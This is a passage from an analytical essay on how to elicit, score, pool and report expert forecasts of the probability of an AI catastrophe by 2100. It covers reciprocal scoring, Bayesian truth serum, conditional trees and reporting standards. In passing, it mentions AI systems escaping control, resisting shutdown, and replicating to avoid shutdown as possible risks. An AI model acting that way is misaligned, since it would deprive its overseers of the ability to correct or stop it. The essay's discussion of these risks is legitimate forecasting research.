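The first row uses the correlation between one year's performance and the next in the Good Judgment Project, so it is about right for next year's geopolitical questions. Nobody has measured the correlation between accuracy on short-range questions and accuracy on a catastrophe in 2100. The 25-year forecasts suggest it is above zero for some subjects, and the XPT gives no sign that it is large. My guess is between 0 and 0.3, which makes any weight above about 1.3 hard to defend. With weights that small, an aggregator loses very little accuracy by counting everyone equally.

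The same applies to AI models. If a model matches superforecasters on ForecastBench, its forecasts on similar questions should get as much weight as theirs, but its forecasts for 2100 should get no extra weight for that result.

Records on AI progress are more tempting to use, since they concern the right subject and favour one side. With equal weights, the two rival models from the section on pooling (0.47% and 18%) gave an estimate of 9.2%. Counting the XPT experts' odds of just under 3 to 1 on the AI questions as evidence for the 18% model would raise the estimate to about 13%. Naively using odds of 65 to 1 would raise it to nearly 18%.

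Neither update is fully justified. The two camps in the adversarial collaboration disagreed more about how soon AI would transform the world, and whether that would end in disaster, than about what AI will be able to do by 2100. Correctly forecasting benchmark scores in 2025 is decent evidence that a forecaster is right about the speed of change, but weak evidence that they are right about disaster.

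It makes more sense to weight forecasters separately on each part of the question. In the four-step chain used earlier, people with good records on AI progress deserve extra weight on whether sufficiently capable systems will exist by 2100, and people with good records on politics perhaps deserve a little extra on how much freedom those systems will get. Nobody has a record on whether AI would escape control or how many people would then die, so only equal weights are justified for those two steps.

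Track records help most with the steps on which panellists already roughly agree, so they have little effect on the overall probability. If the forecasters with the best records on AI questions raise the first step from 80% to 95%, the overall probability rises from 2.2% to 2.7%. If someone persuades the panel to lower the last step from 20% to 2%, it falls from 2.2% to 0.2%.

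## Scoring forecasts whose outcome will not be known in time

If nobody has a relevant record, an organiser might try to pay for accuracy instead. Suppose each panellist will receive $1,000 in 2100, minus $1,000 times their Brier score. If the true risk is 1%, a careless forecast of 0.1% will earn 8 cents less on average than an accurate one. At 5% interest, that difference is worth about a fifth of a cent today, which is too little to justify a weekend of research. The delay doesn't give panellists a reason to lie, because a proper scoring rule stays proper when every payment shrinks by the same factor.

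Forecasters have a reason to understate the risk of a catastrophe that would stop them from being paid. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of an employee who is promised a bonus for accurately forecasting whether their firm will go bankrupt next quarter. The firm won't pay the bonus if it goes bankrupt, so the employee does best by reporting a risk of zero, whatever they believe.

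More generally, suppose money after a catastrophe is worth a fraction k of what it would otherwise be worth. The forecast that maximizes a panellist's expected reward then has odds of

k × p/(1 − p),

where p is the panellist's real estimate. Someone who believes 10% and sets k at 0.1 should report 1.1%. For extinction k is zero, and so is the best report. For an AI catastrophe as defined here, up to nine-tenths of people could survive to collect their winnings, so the distortion would be smaller, but it would still push every forecast down.

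A flat fee removes the distortion, but it also removes the reward for effort. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to pay forecasters soon, using other people's answers instead of the outcome to score them.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a method that works like this:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records and splits them into two teams that have no contact with each other.
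2. Members research the question and share what they find within their own team.
3. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team.
4. The organiser calculates both medians and pays each forecaster more the closer they came to the other team's.

Forecasters get their scores within days, even on a question about 2100. The usual measure of closeness is the squared distance, which, like the Brier score, barely penalizes errors in small probabilities. For a catastrophe, measuring the distance in log odds would make more sense.

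Under this method, people guess what others will guess, so it isn't obvious why they would try to find the truth. Karger and colleagues answer with an example. Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They would say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three answers match and nothing otherwise. If all three say 500 million, nobody gains by changing their answer alone, so honest effort is an equilibrium, but unfortunately all three saying zero is an equilibrium for the same reason.

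Suppose Anna always does the serious work, and the other two know that somebody in the group does. Answering zero can no longer win, so Bob and Charlie have to do the work as well. This argument also assumes that everyone who does the work expects the others who do it to reach the same answer. That assumption looks false for AI catastrophe, since the participants in the adversarial collaboration did weeks of work and still ended far apart.

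Anna also has less influence in the version that Karger and colleagues recommend for real use, which scores forecasters against the other team's median. One conscientious person can block a prize that requires unanimity but can barely change a median. If most of the other team will give the conventional answer, forecasters earn the most by giving it too.

Even careful forecasters can shade their answers heavily towards a conventional estimate. Karger and colleagues prove that forecasters will report their best estimates in a model where they have no shared starting estimate. Suppose instead that everyone starts from 1%, and one forecaster finds private evidence that raises her own estimate to 10%. She knows that her evidence may be a fluke, so she expects the others to have found less alarming evidence on average, and she shades her answer towards 1%. The others shade their answers for the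 same reason, which gives her a reason to shade hers further. If each forecaster's evidence is about as informative as the shared starting estimate, and she cares equally about the truth and the prize, she reports 4.8%, or 1% if she cares only about the prize.

An early online game shows this on a small scale. Two players saw the same picture and scored points when their labels matched. As Lehmann notes, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type only "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

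Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams so that forecasters don't discard evidence only they have. Suppose one forecaster has read an obscure article in a foreign language, and each member of the other team has a 10% chance of finding it. If that team has 50 people, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%, so the forecaster can safely use it. With 12 people, the chance is 28%. Even if someone finds the article, they still have to persuade their teammates before it affects the team's median.

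Collusion is the crudest threat, since two friends on opposite teams can agree on a number and skip the research. Keeping teams anonymous makes this harder, and so does scoring people against several teams instead of one. But people can also coordinate without talking. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers repeatedly played a simple game that paid them for matching reports. They soon settled on false reports that paid better than true ones, while workers on a flat fee were more honest. The experiment shows that a badly designed reward can be worse than none, but it is weak evidence about forecasters doing research, because the game was unusually easy to exploit and honesty took no effort.

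### Tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as oil prices, COVID-19 cases and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned people to compete for prizes based on the actual outcomes, to compete for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, or to join a control group whose prizes were drawn by lot. The table shows each group's median error on a standardized scale where lower is better and the control group's average is zero.

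| Basis for prizes | Error of best estimates | Error of the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters themselves | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People scored against superforecasters' forecasts gave best estimates that were as accurate as those of people scored against actual outcomes, and clearly more accurate than the control group's (p = 0.001). Across the full range of estimates, which included each person's 5th and 95th percentiles, the people scored against actual outcomes were slightly more accurate (p = 0.03). This difference matters for forecasts of rare disasters, which lie in the tails.

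The experiment did not have two groups predict each other, as reciprocal scoring requires. As Lehmann points out, ordinary people predicted the answers of a panel of superforecasters. They had reason to think the panel knew better, and the organisers scored the panel on real outcomes. Predicting the panel's answers was therefore nearly the same task as predicting the truth, but no such panel exists for questions about 2100.

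Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to create a better-informed reference within the method. Forecasters report one after another, and after each report the market closes with some fixed probability. The final forecast then stands in for the outcome. If it is r, someone who reported p earlier receives

r ln(p) + (1 − r) ln(1 − p),

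which is the logarithmic score with r in place of a yes or no. The best report is whatever r the forecaster expects on average. People who think the last forecaster will know everything they know and more, and will reason from the same starting point, should expect r to equal their own estimate on average, so honesty pays.

The two camps on AI start from different priors. A panellist who believes 20% might think there is an 80% chance that the last forecaster will be a sceptic who says 0.1%, and a 20% chance that the last forecaster will say 20%. If panellists are scored against the last forecast, this one can expect to score best by reporting about 4%.

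Karger and colleagues ran the two-team version in August 2020, with about a dozen accurate forecasters on each side. The teams predicted how 13 policies or bundles of policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. Without any contact between them, the teams ranked the policies in much the same order (a correlation of 0.83). In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by 15% on average. These answers are reassuring, although forecasters who misreported their beliefs to win a prize may not have admitted it.

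### Truth serum and surprisingly popular answers

Reciprocal scoring pays for agreement, so it discourages people who know something the others don't. The psychologist Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than people expected. Each person gives their own answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The prediction earns points for accuracy, and the answer earns

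ln(actual share / predicted share).

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same comparison to choose the group's answer. Its example question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. For instance, 60% of people might say yes when the average prediction was that 75% would.

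| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Points for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 75% | 60% | −0.22 |
| No | 25% | 40% | 0.47 |

"No" is the correct answer. It loses the vote but is surprisingly popular, meaning that it gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose 90% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it weren't. People who aren't sure which is true will predict a yes share somewhere in between. The actual share of 60% is lower than those predictions, so the answer must be no. In practice, the people who know that Harrisburg is the capital also know that most others don't, so they vote no but predict many yes votes.

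Across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, this rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The improvement was 48% on capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. Aurélien Baillon, an economist quoted by MIT, notes that if people have no idea what others think and predict an even split, the rule returns the majority's answer.

Somebody already knew the answer to each of these questions. To adapt the method to AI risk, an organiser could ask whether current evidence puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 above 1%. Prelec and colleagues recommend this kind of wording because a group can only find the answer that best fits its evidence.

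The result would then depend on how well panellists understand one another. Suppose half of a panel says yes and expects 70% of the panel to agree, while the other half correctly expects an even split. The average predicted share for "yes" is 60% and the actual share is 50%, so "no" becomes the surprisingly popular answer. The method would treat the yes camp's misjudgment of its colleagues as evidence about AI. This could easily happen, because strong proponents of AI risk in the XPT overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts.

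The evidence that truth serum makes people honest is also weaker than it looks. Lehmann found that most experiments don't explain the scoring and just tell people that honest answers will earn the most. That message does make answers more honest. In one study, people asked hypothetically said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while those who had also received the message said 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when the donations were real. But an organiser could get the same effect without calculating any scores, and the message is true only if everyone else is honest too. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such mechanisms and concluded that nobody should yet recommend them for use in science, policy or business.

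### Rewarding a shared mistake

The main objection to scoring people against one another is that they may all be wrong in the same direction. The two COVID-19 teams' combined median forecast was 280,000 US deaths in 2020, and the actual number was just under 379,000. A forecaster who had expected 379,000 and said so would have lost prize money for being right. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the country had recorded almost three times as many deaths by the end of September. The forecasters' agreement gave no warning of these errors. The forecasters weren't unusually bad, since other projections at the time were similar and the 2020 total was close to their 75th percentile.

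Karger and colleagues accept the objection in their 2022 report on existential risk. They call scores based on other people's judgments a "silver standard" and treat them as stand-ins for accuracy, to be trusted only where they prove useful. These scores could be useful if they reduce random variation in forecasts, reduce bias, or predict what actually happens. To test this, they propose pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, so that each forecaster gives both their own estimate and a prediction of the other team's. As the long-range questions resolve over the years, researchers can check whether the forecasters who predicted the other team's estimates well were also accurate about the events.

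Some early checks are encouraging. Lehmann reports that Atanasov and colleagues tested a related method on low-probability events. The method scores each person against a combination of everyone's forecasts. Compared with a flat fee, it improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* suggests that such scores might also identify good forecasters sooner than a long record of resolved questions would.

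These checks rely on questions that resolve, so they can't reveal a blind spot about unprecedented events. An organiser can still reasonably use reciprocal scores to encourage work and catch carelessness, but a good score isn't a reason to believe someone's estimate of the risk. Under any of these methods, a lone dissenter who is right will probably look like a poor forecaster.

### Conditional trees

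Another approach uses real outcomes that arrive sooner. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A conditional tree starts with an early event and branches according to whether it happens. Each branch has its own probability for the next event, and the last branches give the risk of extinction.

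The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening, given the earlier branches, and that would shift their estimate a lot. From the interviews they wrote 75 questions with precise resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would estimate the extinction risk to be if it did or didn't happen.

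Those answers give a question's value of information, which measures how far a forecaster expects the answer to move their forecast. It depends on both the size and the probability of the shift. For example, one of the study's questions asks whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do something like blocking at least 5% of adult citizens from voting in a national election. Suppose the panellist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% thinks this has a 30% chance of happening if the world is heading for a catastrophe, and a 5% chance if it isn't.

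- If it happens, the odds rise by a factor of 30/5, or 6, from 0.0204 to 0.122. The new probability is 10.9%.
- If it doesn't happen, the odds change by a factor of 70/95, or 0.74, to 0.0150. The new probability is 1.5%.

The indicator has a 5.5% chance of happening overall, and learning whether it happened will move the panellist's estimate by about one percentage point on average. A more dramatic indicator might have a 3% chance of happening in a world heading for catastrophe and a 0.05% chance otherwise. It would raise the estimate to 55% if it happened, but it is so unlikely that the average movement is only 0.12 points, which makes the less dramatic indicator about eight times as useful.

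McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance.

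The comparison slightly favours the new method, because people on forecasting platforms pick questions that interest them, and nobody had chosen the ten platform questions for their bearing on extinction. All the ratings came from eight fairly sceptical superforecasters, who were working quickly on very small probabilities. Even with a ninefold advantage, the new method's questions scored low. The best question in the study, on whether AI will cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response, scored 6.3% of the maximum possible value, while the best platform question scored 0.28%. These low scores fit the adversarial collaboration, where the most useful indicator was expected to close only about one point of the gap between the camps.

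The experts and superforecasters also seemed to want different evidence. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also valued questions about whether developers had aligned AI with human intentions. Both groups were small, so this is only weak evidence, but if an organiser lets one group choose the questions, the answers may not change the other group's forecasts.

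Once an indicator resolves, the organiser can score everyone's forecast of it in the ordinary way. The outcome can also show whether people update their forecasts as they said they would. In the example above, if the voting incident happens and the panellist stays at 2%, the organiser should ask why. McCaslin and colleagues suggest this kind of follow-up when their questions begin to resolve in 2030. But an outcome in 2030 can't show whether the figures of 30% and 5%, on which the update depends, were right.

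### How LEAP's forecasts of other people became forecasts of AI

Asking people to predict one another's answers creates a risk for forecasters and also for readers, who may mistake the result for a forecast of the event itself. LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of the AI progress that had happened. LEAP's first report, in late 2025, presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance the average expert saw of "rapid" AI progress by 2030.

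Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, noticed the problem. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, then showed that the report had mixed up three questions. The main text described the chance of rapid progress, a footnote described the chance that the panel would choose "rapid", and the survey question was about the share of panellists who would choose it.

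The answers can differ a lot. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

That is the expert's best answer if the organisers score by squared error, as LEAP does. If they scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. So an expert with the same belief could answer 23%, 36% or 20%, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

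A reader also can't work backwards from the published figure to the probability of rapid progress. With the same expectations about the panel, an expert who answers 23% thinks rapid progress is only about 4% likely. If the expert expects 60% of the panel to choose "rapid" when it happens and 10% when it doesn't, the same answer implies a 26% chance. Some respondents probably didn't do this calculation. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster later said he had misread it.

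The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended asking about the panel's votes, which anyone can count, because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, so a direct question could never be scored. Karger added that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings. titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the survey, since it concerned one question out of 18.

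titotal's remedy is to ask for the person's own probability first, without a score, and then ask the scoreable questions about the panel. A panel on AI catastrophe should do the same. Suppose the panellist at 0.1% predicts that a group of AI safety researchers will have a median of 15%. That prediction can earn a prize next week, but only the 0.1% belongs in the pooled estimate. If the organiser put the 15% in its place, the panel's geometric mean of odds would rise from 2.1% to 6.0%, although nobody had changed their mind.

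## Reporting the estimate, or deciding not to give one

Once the panellists have answered, the organiser has to choose what to publish. The invented panel's five answers have already produced seven different estimates:

| Method | Estimate | What the organiser has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged log odds, extremized from 50% | 0.32% | Panellists started from even odds and found separate evidence |
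| Averaged log odds, double weight for the two lowest | 1.1% | The two lowest forecasters are more accurate on this question |
| Median | 2.0% | The extreme answers add no information |
| Averaged log odds, equal weights | 2.1% | Panellists share a model and differ through noise or evidence |
| Averaged log odds, double weight for the two highest | 4.0% | The two highest forecasters are more accurate on this question |
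| Arithmetic mean | 8.5% | Each panellist is equally likely to have the right model |
| Averaged log odds, extremized from 0.1% | 9.2% | Panellists started from 0.1% and found separate evidence |

The highest estimate is almost thirty times the lowest (about 1 in 11 against 1 in 310), even though the experts' answers stayed the same. The seven estimates aren't equally defensible, because extremizing requires a shared starting point, which this panel probably lacks. Without the two extremized estimates, the range shrinks to about eightfold. But an organiser who preferred a particular result could still publish the highest or lowest estimate and describe the method accurately.

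### What an honest report contains

Doctors often rely on expert panels where good trials are missing, so medicine has reporting standards for these panels. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, published in 2024, was the first guideline to cover every kind of consensus method in biomedical research. Its study protocol gives two examples of poor reporting: not explaining what counted as consensus, and not explaining how panel members were chosen. The ACCORD checklist, reprinted in *Improving the Transparency and Replicability of Consensus Methods*, also covers whether the organisers registered their plan in advance. A forecasting panel could register its formula, weights and any baseline before anyone answers, so that the organiser can't choose among the seven estimates afterwards.

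For the invented panel, a short report might read:

> Two superforecasters, an economist and two AI safety researchers estimated the probability that, before 2100, AI will cause an event in which more than 10% of people die within five years. Everyone invited took part. They answered privately in November 2026, giving 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 30%. Averaging the log odds of these answers with equal weights, as registered beforehand, gives a pooled estimate of about 2% without extremizing. Other formulas and weights give 1% to 9%. Extremizing gives 0.3% from a baseline of 50% and 9% from a baseline of 0.1%. Each panellist's explanation follows.

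The definition of the event comes first because people often leave it out. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of the probability of "doom" from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy (99.99%), Elon Musk (about 20%) and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (10 to 25%). It notes that "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control to others, so the three figures may not refer to the same event. *Stop talking about p(doom)* adds that some people mean the chance of dying within five or ten years, while others mean the chance of dying soon after superintelligence arrives, if it ever does.

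Readers also need the date of an estimate. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that AIRO's models gave AI less than a 5% chance of killing about a billion people by 2050. When the dashboard opened in September, the figure was 6%. The models produce new forecasts every week, so both figures could be right, but Harford doesn't give a date for his, so a reader can't tell whether the forecasts changed.

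The spread of the forecasts is as important as the median. In the XPT, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. But according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold difference within one group that can't be inferred from the two medians.

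A report on a small panel can include every answer. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes a study of genetically modified crops whose organisers first reported mostly means, minimums and maximums. They later published the experts' separate results because they considered the disagreement one of their most important findings. The answers can stay anonymous, which lets experts respond freely.

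A list of experts' answers doesn't explain why they differ. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends that facilitators find out the reasons for the differences as well as averaging the answers. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*, a 2025 review, checks whether studies report the experts' reasons, their conflicts of interest, the evidence they received and how the result was used.

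The number of digits should match what the organiser knows. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* records one blogger's estimate rising from 3.38% to 17.42% in just over a year. Two decimal places are too precise for a figure that can move by 14 points in a year. For the invented panel, the difference between 2.0% and 2.1% in the table is meaningless, so "about 2%" is precise enough.

### When the range changes a decision

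Whether a thirtyfold range matters depends on what the estimate is for. Suppose a safety measure costs C and removes a share r of the risk of a catastrophe that would do damage worth L. If p is the probability of the catastrophe without the measure, the measure is worth buying when p × r × L is greater than C. The break-even probability is therefore

C / (r × L).

Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, and each measure below would remove a tenth of the risk.

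| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | Pooled estimates above it | Panellists above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.05% | 7 of 7 | 5 of 5 |
| $20 billion | 0.2% | 7 of 7 | 4 of 5 |
| $300 billion | 3% | 3 of 7 | 2 of 5 |
| $1.5 trillion | 15% | 0 of 7 | 1 of 5 |
| $4 trillion | 40% | 0 of 7 | 0 of 5 |

In the first and last rows, the government doesn't need a pooled estimate, because even the panellists who estimated 0.1% and 30% agree about what to do. In the second and fourth rows, every pooling method leads to the same decision, though one panellist would object. The choice of method matters only for the $300 billion measure, which is worth buying according to the arithmetic mean but not the median. An organiser who publishes only one of the two is in effect making the decision for the government.

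The other inputs can be just as uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that nobody knows even whether some policies would help or harm. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies, for example, might keep a dangerous system contained, or it might leave everyone dependent on models with the same weakness. Suppose a measure has a 60% chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding a tenth. On average it removes only 2% of the risk, so every break-even probability in the table rises fivefold. For the $300 billion measure it would be 15%, which is higher than all seven pooled estimates.

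The value of L is also a problem. Some people treat extinction as almost infinitely bad because it would also prevent all future lives. The break-even probability then falls to practically zero, and any nonzero forecast justifies any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief worthwhile because the reward is infinite.

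Forecasters also have to know that p is the probability of the event without the measure under discussion. A reader commenting on a 2024 essay gives the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. The chance of extinction is close to zero only because people will act, so it would be absurd to cite that low figure as a reason to do nothing. The reader adds that with AI it is hard even to describe a world without mitigation, because companies make their systems more controllable to sell them.

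### The case against publishing

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI. The first is to count similar past events, but they find no suitable reference class. The second is to derive the probability from a trusted model. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the thief is searching six known busts for a jewel. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI will develop and how governments will respond.

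When an event has no base rate, an estimate may have to rest on the forecaster's judgment and track record. But if a forecaster with an excellent record on elections predicted an alien landing within a year and gave no evidence, nobody would start preparing for it. Critics of such estimates argue that pooling forecasts doesn't help either if most of the forecasters share the same biases.

They mainly worry about governments using such forecasts. A state that restricts what people may build has to justify this to people who disagree, and it can't do so with a number that the forecaster can't explain. They don't object to using the forecasts in academic work or private decisions, and they don't ask forecasters to stop publishing. They want forecasts to come with a clear account of the process and the evidence, and they praise the XPT for providing one. But they think policymakers should ignore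 surveys that only collect researchers' guesses and publish the aggregate.

Critics of false precision complain that experts turn vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. A published number can also influence the next panel. The XPT's medians are now a natural starting point for anyone forecasting the same risks, particularly if the organisers reward participants for predicting one another. Later panels might then agree more closely without knowing more. This worry looks well founded, given how often Kauk's AI models cited surveys and forecasters in their explanations.

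Harford has similar doubts. Tetlock's forecasting method is to define an event precisely, set a deadline and wait, which doesn't work well when the event is human extinction. Harford quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford also suspects that people make most such predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, rather than to help anyone make a decision.

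Even an accurate estimate may not be the one decision-makers need. Harford retells a story about a large mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't ask whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that accepts an estimate of 2% for the risk from AI still doesn't know whether to guard against engineered viruses or against systems that resist being shut down.

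Some of the people most worried about AI also dislike these numbers. In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that AI will probably kill everyone, objects to the custom of asking for off-the-cuff figures because he thinks it falsely implies that the figures matter a great deal.

### The case for publishing

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger defends reporting estimates on the grounds that people who make decisions about these risks already rely on forecasts. Participants in congressional hearings on AI assume that the risk is large enough to discuss, but they rarely say how large they think it is. A published set of estimates gives them something to disagree with. Karger compares it to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked economists about growth and unemployment since the 1960s so that researchers can follow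 how expectations change.

The table of safety measures supports his first point. A government that turns down the $5 billion measure is acting as though the risk were below 0.05%, lower than any panellist's answer. It may have a good reason, such as doubting that the measure would work or believing that it has no right to impose it. In that case it can state its reason, and people can debate it. If it gives no figures, nobody can tell whether it thinks the risk is tiny or the measure is useless.

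The other argument for giving a number is that words like "unlikely" are vague. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an expert who thinks people are unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. A space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, but "unlikely" could mean either. Both camps in the adversarial collaboration could call an AI catastrophe unlikely, one at 0.12% and the other at 20%, and a committee that heard only the word would think they agreed.

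Alexander accepts that a probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Someone who knows that a coin is fair should say 50% for heads, and so should someone who suspects that it is biased but doesn't know which way. He thinks anyone who wants to know how much the forecaster knows can ask. That works in conversation, but readers of a newspaper or government report usually can't ask, so the organiser has to state how much evidence supports the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander in principle about unique events, but they disagree with him about whether forecasts of human extinction from AI are reliable enough for public policy.

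However, Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice includes a prediction about an event with no reference class, since they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader of the 2024 essay objects that if the forecasts are this unreliable, nobody can be confident of that prediction either. Their better answer is to look for policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, such as whistleblower protection, early warning systems and AI incident reporting. These correspond to the first row of the table, where the pooled estimate doesn't matter. The approach gives less guidance on expensive measures, where a decision to do nothing also relies on a view of the risk.

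There is little public evidence that the numbers improve decisions. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, by a former top-ranked forecaster on the platform Manifold, argues that forecasting hasn't proved very useful. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute has informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't check these claims. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* says that even the organisations that champion forecasting struggle to use it in their own decisions. Karger concedes that officials find it hard to rely on a bare number from strangers recruited online, and easier to rely on an analyst who can explain what drives the risk.

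On balance, these arguments support publishing each expert's answer with the reasons for it. They give much less support to publishing a single headline figure, which critics can more fairly call falsely precise.

### Ranges and sets of probabilities

One compromise is to publish a range. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) allows experts to give bounds on a probability instead of a single value. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* gives a theoretical reason to do this with AI, arguing that the evidence narrows the probability only to a wide range, and that a forecaster's position within it depends on which theory of AI they started with.

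A commenter on that essay objects that people know a great deal about algorithms, politics and economics that an ideal reasoner could use to settle the question. The author replies that evidence helps only if the rival theories predict different things, and that theories of doom and of safety can fit everything seen so far equally well. This explains well why the two camps still disagree, but it may not hold for long. The camps gave very different chances of METR finding by the end of 2030 that AI can replicate and avoid shutdown, so some of the evidence that would separate them could arrive soon.

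A range often doesn't settle the decision. The invented panel's range of 0.1% to 30% includes the 3% break-even point, so a government considering the $300 billion measure needs another rule for deciding. If it always uses the top of the range, it will buy the $1.5 trillion measure because of one panellist's estimate, and if it always uses the bottom, it will reject everything that costs more than $10 billion.

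A small set of probabilities, one for each rival model, is more useful. The panel's two models gave 0.47% and 18%. With those figures, the $300 billion measure is worth buying if the model that gave 18% has at least a 14% chance of being right. The government still has to judge whether its chance is that high.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends supplementing probability with two other measures. He illustrates them with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

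- Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. You know of one star, so your Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6.
- Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. Two sides are certainly blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6.

Someone who is asked for a single probability might say 1/3, since one of the three visible sides has a star. The possible range runs from 1/6 to 4/6 because the die's other three sides are still hidden.

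Experts who give the same probability can differ a lot in how much they think they know. Lohn writes an expert's position as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. A forecast of 25% could therefore come from an expert at 0.25, 0.75 and 0, who thinks they know the odds well, or from one at 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, who admits to knowing almost nothing. To tell them apart, he suggests asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side.

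Combining experts' answers is harder because the result depends on whether the rest of each expert's weight goes to safety or to ignorance. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they are certain of safety for the rest, Dempster's rule, the usual formula, keeps only the combinations in which they agree. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so the combined Belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. If the rest is ignorance instead, 0.68 is the weight on both experts being ignorant, and the combined Belief is 1 − 0.68, or 32%.

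On the invented panel, the same choice moves the result from about 1 in 200 million to 39%. The first figure comes from multiplying all the panellists' odds together, which is the same as extremizing from 50% by a factor of five. Lohn would not use this rule on a panel that shares most of its evidence. He suggests a form of logarithmic pooling, which gives the earlier 2.1% if nobody reports any ignorance. He acknowledges that the competing rules can give strange results, and that nobody knows whether Belief and Plausibility are more accurate than probabilities. An organiser can get most of the benefit by asking his two questions and publishing the answers without combining them.

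### Withholding the pooled figure

An organiser can also decide that a panel disagrees too much to pool its estimates. *Pain score distribution*, a study of two kinds of elbow surgery, asked experts to estimate patients' pain scores. The estimates were so far apart that the researchers didn't average them and instead held an online meeting, where the experts agreed on a joint estimate.

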